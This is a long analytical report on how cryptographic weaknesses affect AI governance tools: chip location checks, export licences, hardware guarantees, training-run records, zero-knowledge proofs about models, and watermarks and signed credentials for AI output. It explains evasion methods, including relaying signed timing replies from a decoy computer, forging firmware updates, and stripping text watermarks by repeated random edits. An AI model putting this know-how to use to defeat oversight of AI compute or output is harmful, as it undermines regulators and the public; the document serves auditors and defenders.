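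Nobody has published the real figure, and the available clues are weak. Garrett points out that Chrome plans to distrust P-256 keys for certificate authorities but not for individual websites, while it already rejects 1,024-bit RSA everywhere. That may mean P-256 is still harder to break than RSA-1024, although browser makers also have to consider how many websites a change would disrupt. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, cites an outside guess of between 2^64 and 2^85 operations and labels it speculation. At the prices above, that would cost between $640,000 and $1.3 trillion, a range too wide to be of much use. Petersson also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but didn't yet know the details.

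The company could instead use RSA-2048 inside the same TPM, which would survive the first failure case. Garrett warns that RSA signing is much slower, which matters if every connection needs a signature from the chip. The company should first install the latest firmware, because AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a timing flaw in RSA decryption that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify attestation keys. The flaw is a coding error, so an update can fix it.

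Login keys such as the YubiKey have a similar problem. Petersson notes that the owner can't update a YubiKey's firmware, and that only newer versions support P-384 for logging in to websites. Even with a newer version, the website decides which algorithms to accept. Petersson still rates these keys among the best defences against stolen passwords, so replacing one with a password because of P-256 would be a mistake.

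The cost comparison also depends on how much each key protects. Suppose breaking a P-256 key costs $5 million. Nobody would spend that to impersonate one office laptop, so a P-256 key in its TPM would be adequate. Intel's root key uses the same curve, but an attacker who broke it could forge reports for every TDX server. Someone who had already copied the encrypted weights of a model that cost $200 million to train would find that well worth $5 million.

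## Checking compliance with rules on AI chips and training

A government checking another country's data centres cannot choose the hardware or guard the room that holds it, as a company relying on attestation can. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know where exported chips end up. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that NVIDIA's chief executive acknowledged in a Senate hearing that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China. Governments that agreed to limit the size of training runs, or rival developers that agreed to slow down, would also need evidence of what each other's chips compute.

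Checking compliance is the hardest setting for cryptography. The party under inspection owns the chips, so it can open them and try to extract their keys. It may be a state with its own codebreakers and the money for an attack that almost nobody else could afford. If it learns to forge signatures, it will keep that secret, because forged evidence works only while the other side trusts it. The evidence must also stay trustworthy for years. Two governments might argue in 2035 about a training run from 2027, and by then a quantum computer may be able to forge the signatures on the record. After the December findings, each side in a negotiation would have to wonder whether the other can already forge them.

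### Locating a chip with signed, timed replies

To check a chip's location, a landmark server at a known site sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time, t. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so with t in milliseconds:

maximum distance = 300 km × t ÷ 2

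Suppose a buyer says a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 km, but the verifier should use the 600 km limit because a smuggler might have a faster radio link.

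A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but the chip can't look closer unless someone else can answer for it. Officials therefore "can rule out that the chip is further away", as a researcher explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. GPS is less suitable because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

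Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to an unexplained delay of only a fifth of a millisecond. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also can't show who is using the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia.

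Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It favours a central system of timed replies, with inspectors following up leads, but says the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

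Neighbouring machines could instead regularly confirm each other's presence. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, according to an expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This method reveals less about where the machines are, but each machine must still prove its identity.

### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

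NVIDIA introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and it will continue to check customers' sites in person.

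A program on each server collects measurements signed by the GPU, and an NVIDIA service checks them daily or on demand. This process, called attestation, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the older Hopper chips can report their status but can't prove it. NVIDIA's technical description explains how the service confirms a GPU's identity and firmware, but not how it determines the GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service uses server telemetry and communication delays. An auditor should ask whether the GPU itself signs each timed reply, because if ordinary software on the server reports the delay, the server's owner could change it.

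The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says staff at NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

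On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law.

The Act may not lead to any cryptographic checks. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version proposed in June, would accept on-site audits, timed replies, or "periodic attestations" that a company still has its chips. These attestations are statements by the company, not the signed reports that chips produce. The text also says it does not direct the government to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the final rule, so an auditor can't yet tell which algorithms compliance will depend on.

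### Licences and hardware guarantees

A government could use licences to limit how long a chip runs at full speed. The issuer signs a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date or an amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops if it doesn't receive a new licence in time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) argues that a firmware update might be enough to add licensing to existing chips, including NVIDIA's H100, but that this licensing would be vulnerable to physical attack.

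Licensing is still a proposal for AI chips, and NVIDIA opposes anything like it. In Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company argues that kill switches would give hackers a way in. The objection has some merit, since anyone who stole the issuer's key could license smuggled chips, and a fault at the issuer could stop legitimate customers' work.

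The choice of signature scheme matters more than usual here because the public key that checks the licences may be fixed in the chip. Hash-based LMS signatures would suit the task. Renewing licences for a million chips four times a year would take 4 million signatures a year, and the largest standard LMS key can make about 34 million, so one key would last about eight years. It would also remain secure in the first three failure cases.

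Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would enforce more detailed rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a separate processor, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering, to monitor the AI chip. The processor might, for example, block connections to a cluster above an agreed size. Both sides could inspect the processor's design, and later agree on new rules and load them as signed updates.

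FlexHEGs are also still a proposal. Their greatest weakness is the update process, because an owner who can forge an update can replace the rules with ones that permit everything. A seal on the enclosure wouldn't reveal the change, since the owner never has to open the enclosure to make it. Requiring signatures from both governments wouldn't stop a forger if both keys use the same broken algorithm.

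### Records of training runs

A developer could also keep records that an inspector later checks by repeating small parts of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes such a system, in which chips occasionally store a digest of the weights they are training. Inspectors then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for every digest they find.

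To account for a run, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings for each segment between them, and publishes a hash commitment to the whole record. The inspector then picks segments at random, repeats the training from the saved weights and checks that it arrives at the next saved set. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

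1 − (1 − f)^n

If a run has 10,000 segments and 5% of them are false, an inspector who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of catching the developer, using 0.5% of the original run's computation. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 39%, and the inspector would need to check 459 segments to raise it to 99%. The inspector has to choose the segments after the developer commits, because otherwise the developer could falsify only segments that wouldn't be checked.

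Two honest runs of the same segment can differ slightly, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order and the order affects rounding. An inspector who tolerates these differences gives a cheat some room. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used that tolerance to produce false training records with less computation than real training needs. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed most of the problem by recording how the first run rounded its numbers, which let them reproduce training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

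These are research prototypes tested on small models, and no public agreement relies on them. They cover only the training runs a developer discloses. Shavit's chip records are meant to expose secret runs, but an owner who can forge firmware updates could turn off the recording. The inspector would then need to know how many chips the developer has and what each was doing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about models

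An inspector who repeats a segment of training must see the weights and data, which a developer or a state may refuse to show. A zero-knowledge proof that a committed model produced a particular answer avoids this disclosure.

The proof expresses the whole computation as equations between polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so if the point comes from p possible values, a false equation passes with probability at most d/p. With d = 2^30 and p = 2^255, that is 2^−225. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before learning which point the verifier will use, and most of the cryptographic assumptions come from that commitment.

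Proving that a model produced a given answer takes far more computation than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang did this for a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes on a GPU, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the GPU costs $1 an hour, each proof costs up to 25 cents. If the input was about 2,000 tokens long, running the model would have taken well under a second, so proving took a few thousand times as long. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues reported proofs in under 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2. A service that answered 100 million questions a day could not afford 25 cents per proof for every answer, but it could prove a few that an inspector chose at random afterwards.

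Proofs of training are much further from practical use. The prover in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) needed 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with just 10 million parameters. The finished proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the training took. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would still have to improve enormously to prove a frontier training run.

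Even a perfect proof covers only the model the developer committed to. It doesn't show that the developer has no other model.

### Pairings or hashes

Many of the smallest proofs use pairings, an operation on special elliptic curves that lets a verifier check a multiplication without seeing the numbers. The NSA's December advisory lists pairing-based cryptography among the items operators should look for. Valsorda warns that the name of BLS12-381, a common pairing curve, is misleading because the size that matters is 255 bits. Nobody has confirmed that the December weakness affects these curves, but an auditor should not assume they are safe.

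In a common pairing-based design, the setup publishes the points s·G, s²·G and so on, where G is a point on the curve and s is a secret number that the organisers then destroy. A commitment to any polynomial is a single point of 48 bytes. Anyone who learns s can open commitments to false values. An attacker who solved the elliptic-curve problem once, for s·G, would learn s and could forge every later proof that uses the setup.

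Hash-based proofs have no such secret. The developer puts the polynomials' values in a Merkle tree, opens a random sample of them, and shows that the sample is consistent with a polynomial of the right degree.

| | Pairing-based proofs | Hash-based proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size | From about 200 bytes to a few kilobytes | Tens of kilobytes to several megabytes |
| Secret setup | Usually | No |
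| Main assumption | Elliptic-curve problems on curves of about 256 bits | The strength of a hash function |
| Quantum computer | Can forge proofs | No known practical attack |

The larger size of hash-based proofs hardly matters for checking AI models. An inspector can easily store a 1-megabyte proof, and the computation needed to produce it is a much greater obstacle. Hash-based proofs are therefore the better choice for evidence that has to last for years.

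They still need some scrutiny. Many of them use hash functions designed to reduce the computation needed for proofs, such as Poseidon, which have had far less study than SHA-256. Anthropic's models have found a small improvement in attacks on Poseidon. Designers of some systems also relied on a conjecture about error-correcting codes to choose their settings. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved strong versions of that conjecture. Designers can respond by checking more samples, which makes proofs larger.

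A supplier may also call a system hash-based even though its last step compresses the result into a short pairing-based proof. An inspector who receives only the short proof relies on the security of the pairing. Other proofs, such as zkLLM's, rely on an elliptic curve without using pairings, so the inspector should ask which assumption protects the final proof.

### Applying the four failure cases

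| Failure case | Timed replies | Licences and FlexHEGs | Training records | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | Forgeable if the chip's key or any certificate above it uses one | Forgeable if the issuer's key uses one | Digests still bind; dates and chip signatures that use these curves become doubtful | Proofs on pairing curves may be forgeable; hash-based proofs hold |
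| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | Forgeable unless post-quantum | Forgeable unless post-quantum | Digests still bind; all older signatures become doubtful | All elliptic-curve proofs forgeable; hash-based proofs hold |
| Lattice schemes fail | No effect unless the chip uses ML-DSA | No effect unless the issuer uses ML-DSA | No effect unless dates rely on ML-DSA | No effect except on lattice-based proofs |
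| A cipher or hash function fails | If the hash fails, signatures may be forgeable | As for timed replies | If the hash fails, a developer may be able to swap saved weights | If the hash fails, hash-based proofs and many others may be forgeable |

Timed replies can fail as a location check even when the physics behind them holds. Suppose a smuggler takes the Johor chip to Shenzhen and computes its private key from the public one. A cheap computer left in Johor can then sign the replies with that key. The landmark correctly measures the distance to that computer, and the verifier concludes that the chip never moved.

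NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs sign with P-384, which would remain secure in the first case, but Fleet Intelligence attests only newer chips, so the auditor has to ask which algorithm those use. Chips could instead authenticate their replies with a secret key shared with the verifier, a method that would remain secure in the first three cases. The verifier could then forge a chip's replies, so this method suits a government checking exports better than two governments that distrust each other.

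If the assumptions behind zero-knowledge proofs were broken, people could forge proofs of false claims about models. This usually wouldn't expose the weights, because many designs hide them even from someone with unlimited computing power. Like hash commitments, proofs reliably dated before the break would still be trustworthy evidence.

### Why physical evidence should come first

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the sales records and look for broken seals. None of these checks depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. If 2% of the chips a company claims to have are missing, an inspector who asks to see 200 chosen at random has a 98% chance of finding that at least one is missing, by the formula above.

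Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 45 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that much demand, and satellite images of the cooling equipment might reveal it.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What keeps its value if signatures fail |
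|---|---|---|
| Location checks | NVIDIA's software in use on over 100,000 GPUs; legal requirement pending | Site visits, sales records |
| Renewable licences | Proposed | Very little |
| FlexHEGs | Proposed | Seals on the enclosure |
| Training records | Small research prototypes | Repeating segments; power use; chip counts |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working software for models far smaller than the frontier | Hash-based proofs; tests with the inspector present |

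Proposals for international AI agreements already rely heavily on evidence that does not depend on special features in the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including energy monitoring, customs data, whistleblowers and several kinds of inspection. Only two depend on such features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people, and warns that much of the technology still has to be built or tested.

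Physical evidence has serious limits too. Inspectors can't easily use power readings to distinguish a forbidden training run from a day of heavy customer use, and a developer could split a run among ten buildings that each draw 4.5 megawatts. Better chips and training methods will also reduce the power needed to reach a given ability. Inspections are slow, and the country being inspected has to allow them. CSET finds that timed replies are more cost-effective and scale better with the number of chips.

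In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer proposes dropping location tracking and relying on vetting customers, overseeing resellers and monitoring cloud services. Hoefer, who works in government relations, argues that tracking would do little, but ignores its value in helping inspectors decide where to look. Monitoring cloud services would, however, help to catch companies that rent chips remotely, which location checks can't do. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes a range of checks that governments could put in place within about a year.

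We think physical evidence should come first, with cryptography used to reduce the number of inspections and to answer questions that inspections can't. Cryptographic evidence is cheaper and more detailed, but a state that secretly breaks one algorithm could falsify all of it at once. By contrast, a state would need separate work to hide a building full of chips from inspectors, from satellites and from the local electricity company.

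Under CSET's plan, inspectors follow up leads from the timed replies, so they would never visit a site that forged its replies successfully. Some visits therefore have to be random, including to sites whose digital records look perfect. Inspectors should also sometimes read power meters in person, because a meter that reports over the internet usually signs its readings, and those signatures could be forged too.

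## Marking AI-generated content: watermarks and signed credentials

Someone who comes across a photograph or an essay online and wants to know whether AI made it has only the file to go on. Companies can mark their AI output with a watermark or a signed credential. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as a slight preference for certain words. A signed credential is a readable statement attached to the file, recording who made it and how. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a credential can describe an edit precisely but may disappear when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark carries less information but is more likely to survive copying.

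Watermarks and signed credentials also depend on different cryptography. Most text watermarks use a secret key and a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Credentials use public-key signatures, like those on model files, so the December findings threaten credentials much more than they threaten watermarks.

### A watermark in the choice of words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme simple enough to work through by hand. Before the model chooses each word, the software feeds the secret key and the previous word into a pseudorandom function, which labels part of the vocabulary "green". The software then makes the green words somewhat more likely.

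Suppose the model has written "The morning was" and has four candidates for the next word. The software multiplies the probability of each green word by 3.5, then rescales all four probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Next word | Green? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | No | 40% | 20% |
| mild | Yes | 30% | 52.5% |
| wet | No | 20% | 10% |
| grim | Yes | 10% | 17.5% |

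The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It works out which words were green and counts them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word text written without the key should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. For G green words, the score is:

z = (G − 100) ÷ 7.1

A marked text with 140 green words scores 5.7. Unmarked text would contain that many by chance about once in 130 million tries.

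The operator still has to choose a threshold. If the detector flags any 200-word text with at least 130 green words, its false-positive rate is about 1 in 75,000, so a university that checked 75,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about one student. Short texts give much weaker evidence. A 20-word text with 14 green words has the same proportion of green words as the marked text above, but that result occurs by chance about one time in 17.

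### SynthID

Google's SynthID is probably the best-known watermark in wide use. Google applies it to text, images, audio and video from its models, and said in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content. Since November 2025, people have been able to upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version, which chooses each word through a tournament. The model draws several candidates at random from its usual probabilities. A function of the key and the preceding few words gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. Candidates compete in pairs, and the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. The winners go on to further rounds with new numbers. When two different words compete, the winner has a 1 three-quarters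 of the time, compared with half the time for a word chosen without the key. The detector averages these numbers over the text.

Google tried this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. The tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. But under any one key, the same preceding words always produce the same numbers, so someone who sent one prompt thousands of times might notice that certain words came up too often.

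SynthID marks images differently, using one neural network to add a pattern and another to detect it. The pattern's security doesn't rely on any published hard computational problem, so it depends on testing and on keeping the networks secret. A public checking service helps honest viewers, but it also lets a forger test whether an edit has removed the mark.

### What "undetectable" means

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a much stricter standard. A tester receives the original model and a second model, which is either another copy of the original or the watermarked version. The tester may send both as many prompts as an efficient program could, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient test D:

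|Pr[D(original, original) = 1] − Pr[D(original, marked) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other such power. An undetectable watermark can't make the text worse in any way that an efficient program could measure, because that program could then tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text.

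Their construction treats each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary, and works in three steps.

1. The model writes the opening of its response with ordinary randomness, until its choices have used up λ random bits. This opening, r, is almost certainly unique and serves as a label for the response.
2. For each later bit, numbered j, the software uses the key, r and j to compute a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 if u is no greater than the model's own probability of a 1, and otherwise a 0.
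3. The detector tries each possible opening as r and recomputes the numbers. It scores a 1 as ln(1/u) and a 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)), then adds up the scores.

If the model would have written a 1 with probability 0.7, u falls below 0.7 in 70% of cases, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Unmarked text scores an average of 1 per bit. Marked text averages 1.69 on bits where the model was equally likely to write a 0 or a 1, but only 1 on bits the model was certain about. The answer to a question with only one correct response therefore can't be watermarked.

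The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography needs this assumption. A working version would also depend on the security of the function an engineer chose, perhaps one built from AES or SHA-256.

The proof is a poor guide to how much text the detector needs in practice. If each token contains 2 bits of randomness and λ is 128, an average marked response would need about 145,000 tokens to be detected at the threshold used in the proof. An operator willing to accept one false alarm in a million could detect one with a few hundred.

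The scheme is also fragile, because if someone changes one word in the opening, the detector can't recover r. Christ and colleagues give a second version that starts a new label at intervals, so one long unedited passage is enough for detection, but edits scattered throughout the text still defeat it.

### Codes that survive editing

An error-correcting code adds a pattern to a message so that a receiver can recover the message even if some bits change. These patterns are usually easy to see, but Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built codes that look random to anyone without the decoding key. To watermark text, the software replaces the model's random numbers with a fresh codeword, and the detector looks for the pattern in the finished text. In theory, the mark can survive random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50% and random deletions at any fixed rate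 below 100%.

The decoding key is a secret list of checks. Each check covers a few positions in the codeword that should together contain an even number of 1s. Suppose a check covers three positions, and editing and the model's choices flip each bit with probability 20%. The check still holds with probability (1 + 0.6³) ÷ 2, or 60.8%. Out of 1,000 such checks, about 608 would hold, compared with about 500 in unmarked text.

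Larger checks are harder for an attacker to find, but they weaken the signal. With ten positions per check, the probability falls to 50.3%, and the detector would need nearly 700,000 checks to reach a score of 5.

This robustness requires stronger assumptions. One is that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, meaning that an attacker can't efficiently recover unknown bits from a long list of equations when some of the listed answers are wrong. LPN resembles the problem behind lattice schemes, but an attack on one may not work on the other. Christ and Gunn need either LPN to resist unusually powerful attackers or LPN combined with a second assumption, planted XOR, which is that nobody can efficiently tell a random table of bits from one that conceals small groups of rows that cancel out. Cryptographers have studied LPN for decades, but planted XOR much less.

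### How secure the codes are at practical lengths

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first estimates for real models, testing the original codes on text from DeepSeek and images from Stable Diffusion. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) examined a newer design that scrambles a Reed–Solomon code, the kind used in QR codes. This design can also survive edits chosen by an attacker, but it relies on a conjecture that nobody had previously tested at practical sizes.

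| Code and use | Attacker's goal | Estimated cost | What 128-bit security would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, text | Detect the mark | As little as 2^22 operations | Larger checks and better key generation |
| Original code, text | Remove the mark | At most 2^75 operations for codes of up to 2^17 bits | A code of more than 2^24 bits |
| Original code, images | Detect the mark | Under 2^46 operations | Different settings |
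| Newer code, 300 words of text | Detect the mark | 2^29 to 2^58 marked responses | 1,000 to 1,600 words for GPT-2; 3,500 to 4,400 for Llama-2-7B |

A laptop can perform 2^22 operations, about 4 million, in well under a second. Wang and colleagues propose fixes that make detection harder, but they conclude that removal is a problem for text because no model writes responses long enough for a 2^24-bit code. On DeepSeek, the original detector also couldn't find the text watermark at reasonable text quality, because the model's choices contained too little randomness.

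The newer code's figures count responses rather than operations, so they aren't directly comparable. Even the lowest, 2^29, means collecting about 540 million responses marked with the same key. A provider could prevent that by changing keys regularly, but its detector would then have to try every old key. The lengths in the last column protect against only one test, and a better test would require longer responses. Both language models are several years old, so an auditor should ask for measurements on the model in use.

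### Content Credentials

The main standard for signed credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose format is called Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera with built-in support for the format, and that Adobe's software and some AI image generators also attach these credentials.

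Suppose an image generator produces a picture. It writes a set of assertions stating, for example, that AI made the picture and when. It adds a digest of the file's bytes, which ties the assertions to this picture, and signs a claim that covers both. It also includes a certificate identifying the signer and, ideally, a timestamp from an independent authority. The whole package is called a manifest.

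A viewer's software can reach three increasingly strong conclusions about a manifest. "Well-formed" means it follows the rules of the format. "Valid" also means the signature matches and nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed. "Trusted" adds that the signer's certificate leads back to a root on a list the software accepts. Anyone can create a valid manifest using a certificate they issued to themselves, so a viewer who wants to know who signed a picture needs a "trusted" result.

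C2PA (2025) maintains one list of trusted certificate issuers for signers and another for timestamp authorities. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's requirements can apply to join the list for signers. A timestamp shows that the signer's certificate was still current at the time of signing. C2PA's *Content Credentials* says that software can therefore keep validating old signatures indefinitely, but this is true only while the timestamp's own algorithm remains unbroken.

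Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, permits these algorithms:

| Purpose | Permitted algorithms |
|---|---|
| Signatures | ECDSA with P-256, P-384 or P-521; Ed25519; RSA with keys of at least 2,048 bits |
| Digests | SHA-256, SHA-384, SHA-512 |

None of the signature algorithms listed by C2PA is post-quantum, and the standard forbids software from supporting any others. A company therefore can't add ML-DSA to its credentials until the standard changes. An auditor also has to check the certificate to identify the curve, because the label "ES256" usually indicates a P-256 key, but the rules also allow a P-384 or P-521 key.

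A genuine signature on a picture, like one on a model, doesn't make the signer's claims true. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated picture, the camera may sign the result as an ordinary photograph. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also describes attackers who remove a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This advice is sound for any decision that would rest on the credential alone. A credential is more useful alongside a watermark, because a picture needs investigating if its credential describes a photograph but its watermark indicates AI.

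### Removing a mark by ordinary editing

Removing a credential takes no skill. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads to websites remove it, often unintentionally, so a missing credential is not evidence of where a picture came from.

Removing a text watermark takes more work, but it doesn't require breaking any cryptography. Suppose someone replaces 60 randomly chosen words out of the 200 in the green-word example. A word keeps its green bias only if both it and the word before it are unchanged, and about 49% of the words meet that condition. The expected number of green words falls from 140 to about 120, which is too few for the detector to flag the text.

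A better watermark might survive that edit, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can survive every edit that preserves quality. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. Strong watermarks are impossible under two premises:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
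- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Enough of these changes, made one after another, can lead from the original to almost any other good answer.

If a watermark detector rarely flags unwatermarked text, it can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who keeps making small changes and rejects any that reduce quality will therefore almost certainly end up with an answer the detector doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which scheme the company used.

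Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three text watermarks. Average detection scores, which had ranged from 3.5 to 8.2, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 1.645. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the original texts only slightly better.

The second premise is easier to dispute than the first, because some prompts have so few good answers that small changes can't lead from one to another. But a watermark also needs many acceptable answers to choose from, so watermarking tends to fail on those prompts too. A better objection is that the attacker ends up with a different answer of equal quality, which is fine for a student who needs any good essay but less useful to someone who wants to pass off a particular image as a photograph.

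Christ and colleagues proved that anyone with a fairly strong form of access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

Watermarks can still achieve weaker goals. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest using them to keep AI-generated text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation harder, and trace exact copies. Many people who copy a chatbot's answer won't bother to edit it. The safety claim in an inventory should therefore be something like "detects unedited output from this model" rather than "detects AI-generated text".

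### Applying the four failure cases

A break could let someone detect, forge or remove a mark. The table lists these harms separately and adds a row for LPN because the four standard cases don't cover it.

| Failure case | Learning that a mark is present | Forging a mark | Removing a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | No change | Credentials, certificates and timestamps that use P-256 or Ed25519 become forgeable | No change; editing already works |
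| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | No change | Every credential permitted by version 2.3 becomes forgeable | No change |
| Lattice schemes fail | No change | No effect until C2PA adopts ML-DSA | No change |
| A cipher or hash function fails | Outsiders may detect watermarks that use it | Watermarks may become forgeable; if the hash fails, one credential may fit two different files | Easier for watermarks, because attackers can check their own edits |
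| LPN fails | Outsiders may detect watermarks that use the original pseudorandom codes | Depends on the design | Easier for the same watermarks |

Credentials are readable by design, so learning that one is present does no harm. Detecting a watermark also does little direct harm, but an attacker who can detect it can tell when their edits have removed it.

Forgery matters most for credentials. If P-256 is broken, a forger could sign a fabricated image as if it came from a well-known camera maker or news agency. C2PA's trust lists can include a date after which software stops trusting a certificate authority. Software compares that date with the credential's timestamp, so older credentials would remain trusted if their timestamps use an unbroken algorithm.

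An attacker can sometimes forge a watermark without breaking its cryptography. A mark that survives small edits also survives a malicious one, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a chatbot's medical advice, and the company would then appear to have given the dangerous answer. Some pseudorandom codes also have a public key that lets anyone add the mark, so the mark can't show who added it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a way to hide a digital signature in the text, which anyone can check but only the private key's owner should be able to create. This makes forgery harder, but the watermark then also depends on the security of the signature scheme.

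### What EU law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that AI made it. Cobalt, a law firm, confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite amendments that postponed other parts of the law. According to Ropes & Gray, another law firm, systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so it now covers both old and new systems. The European Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking.

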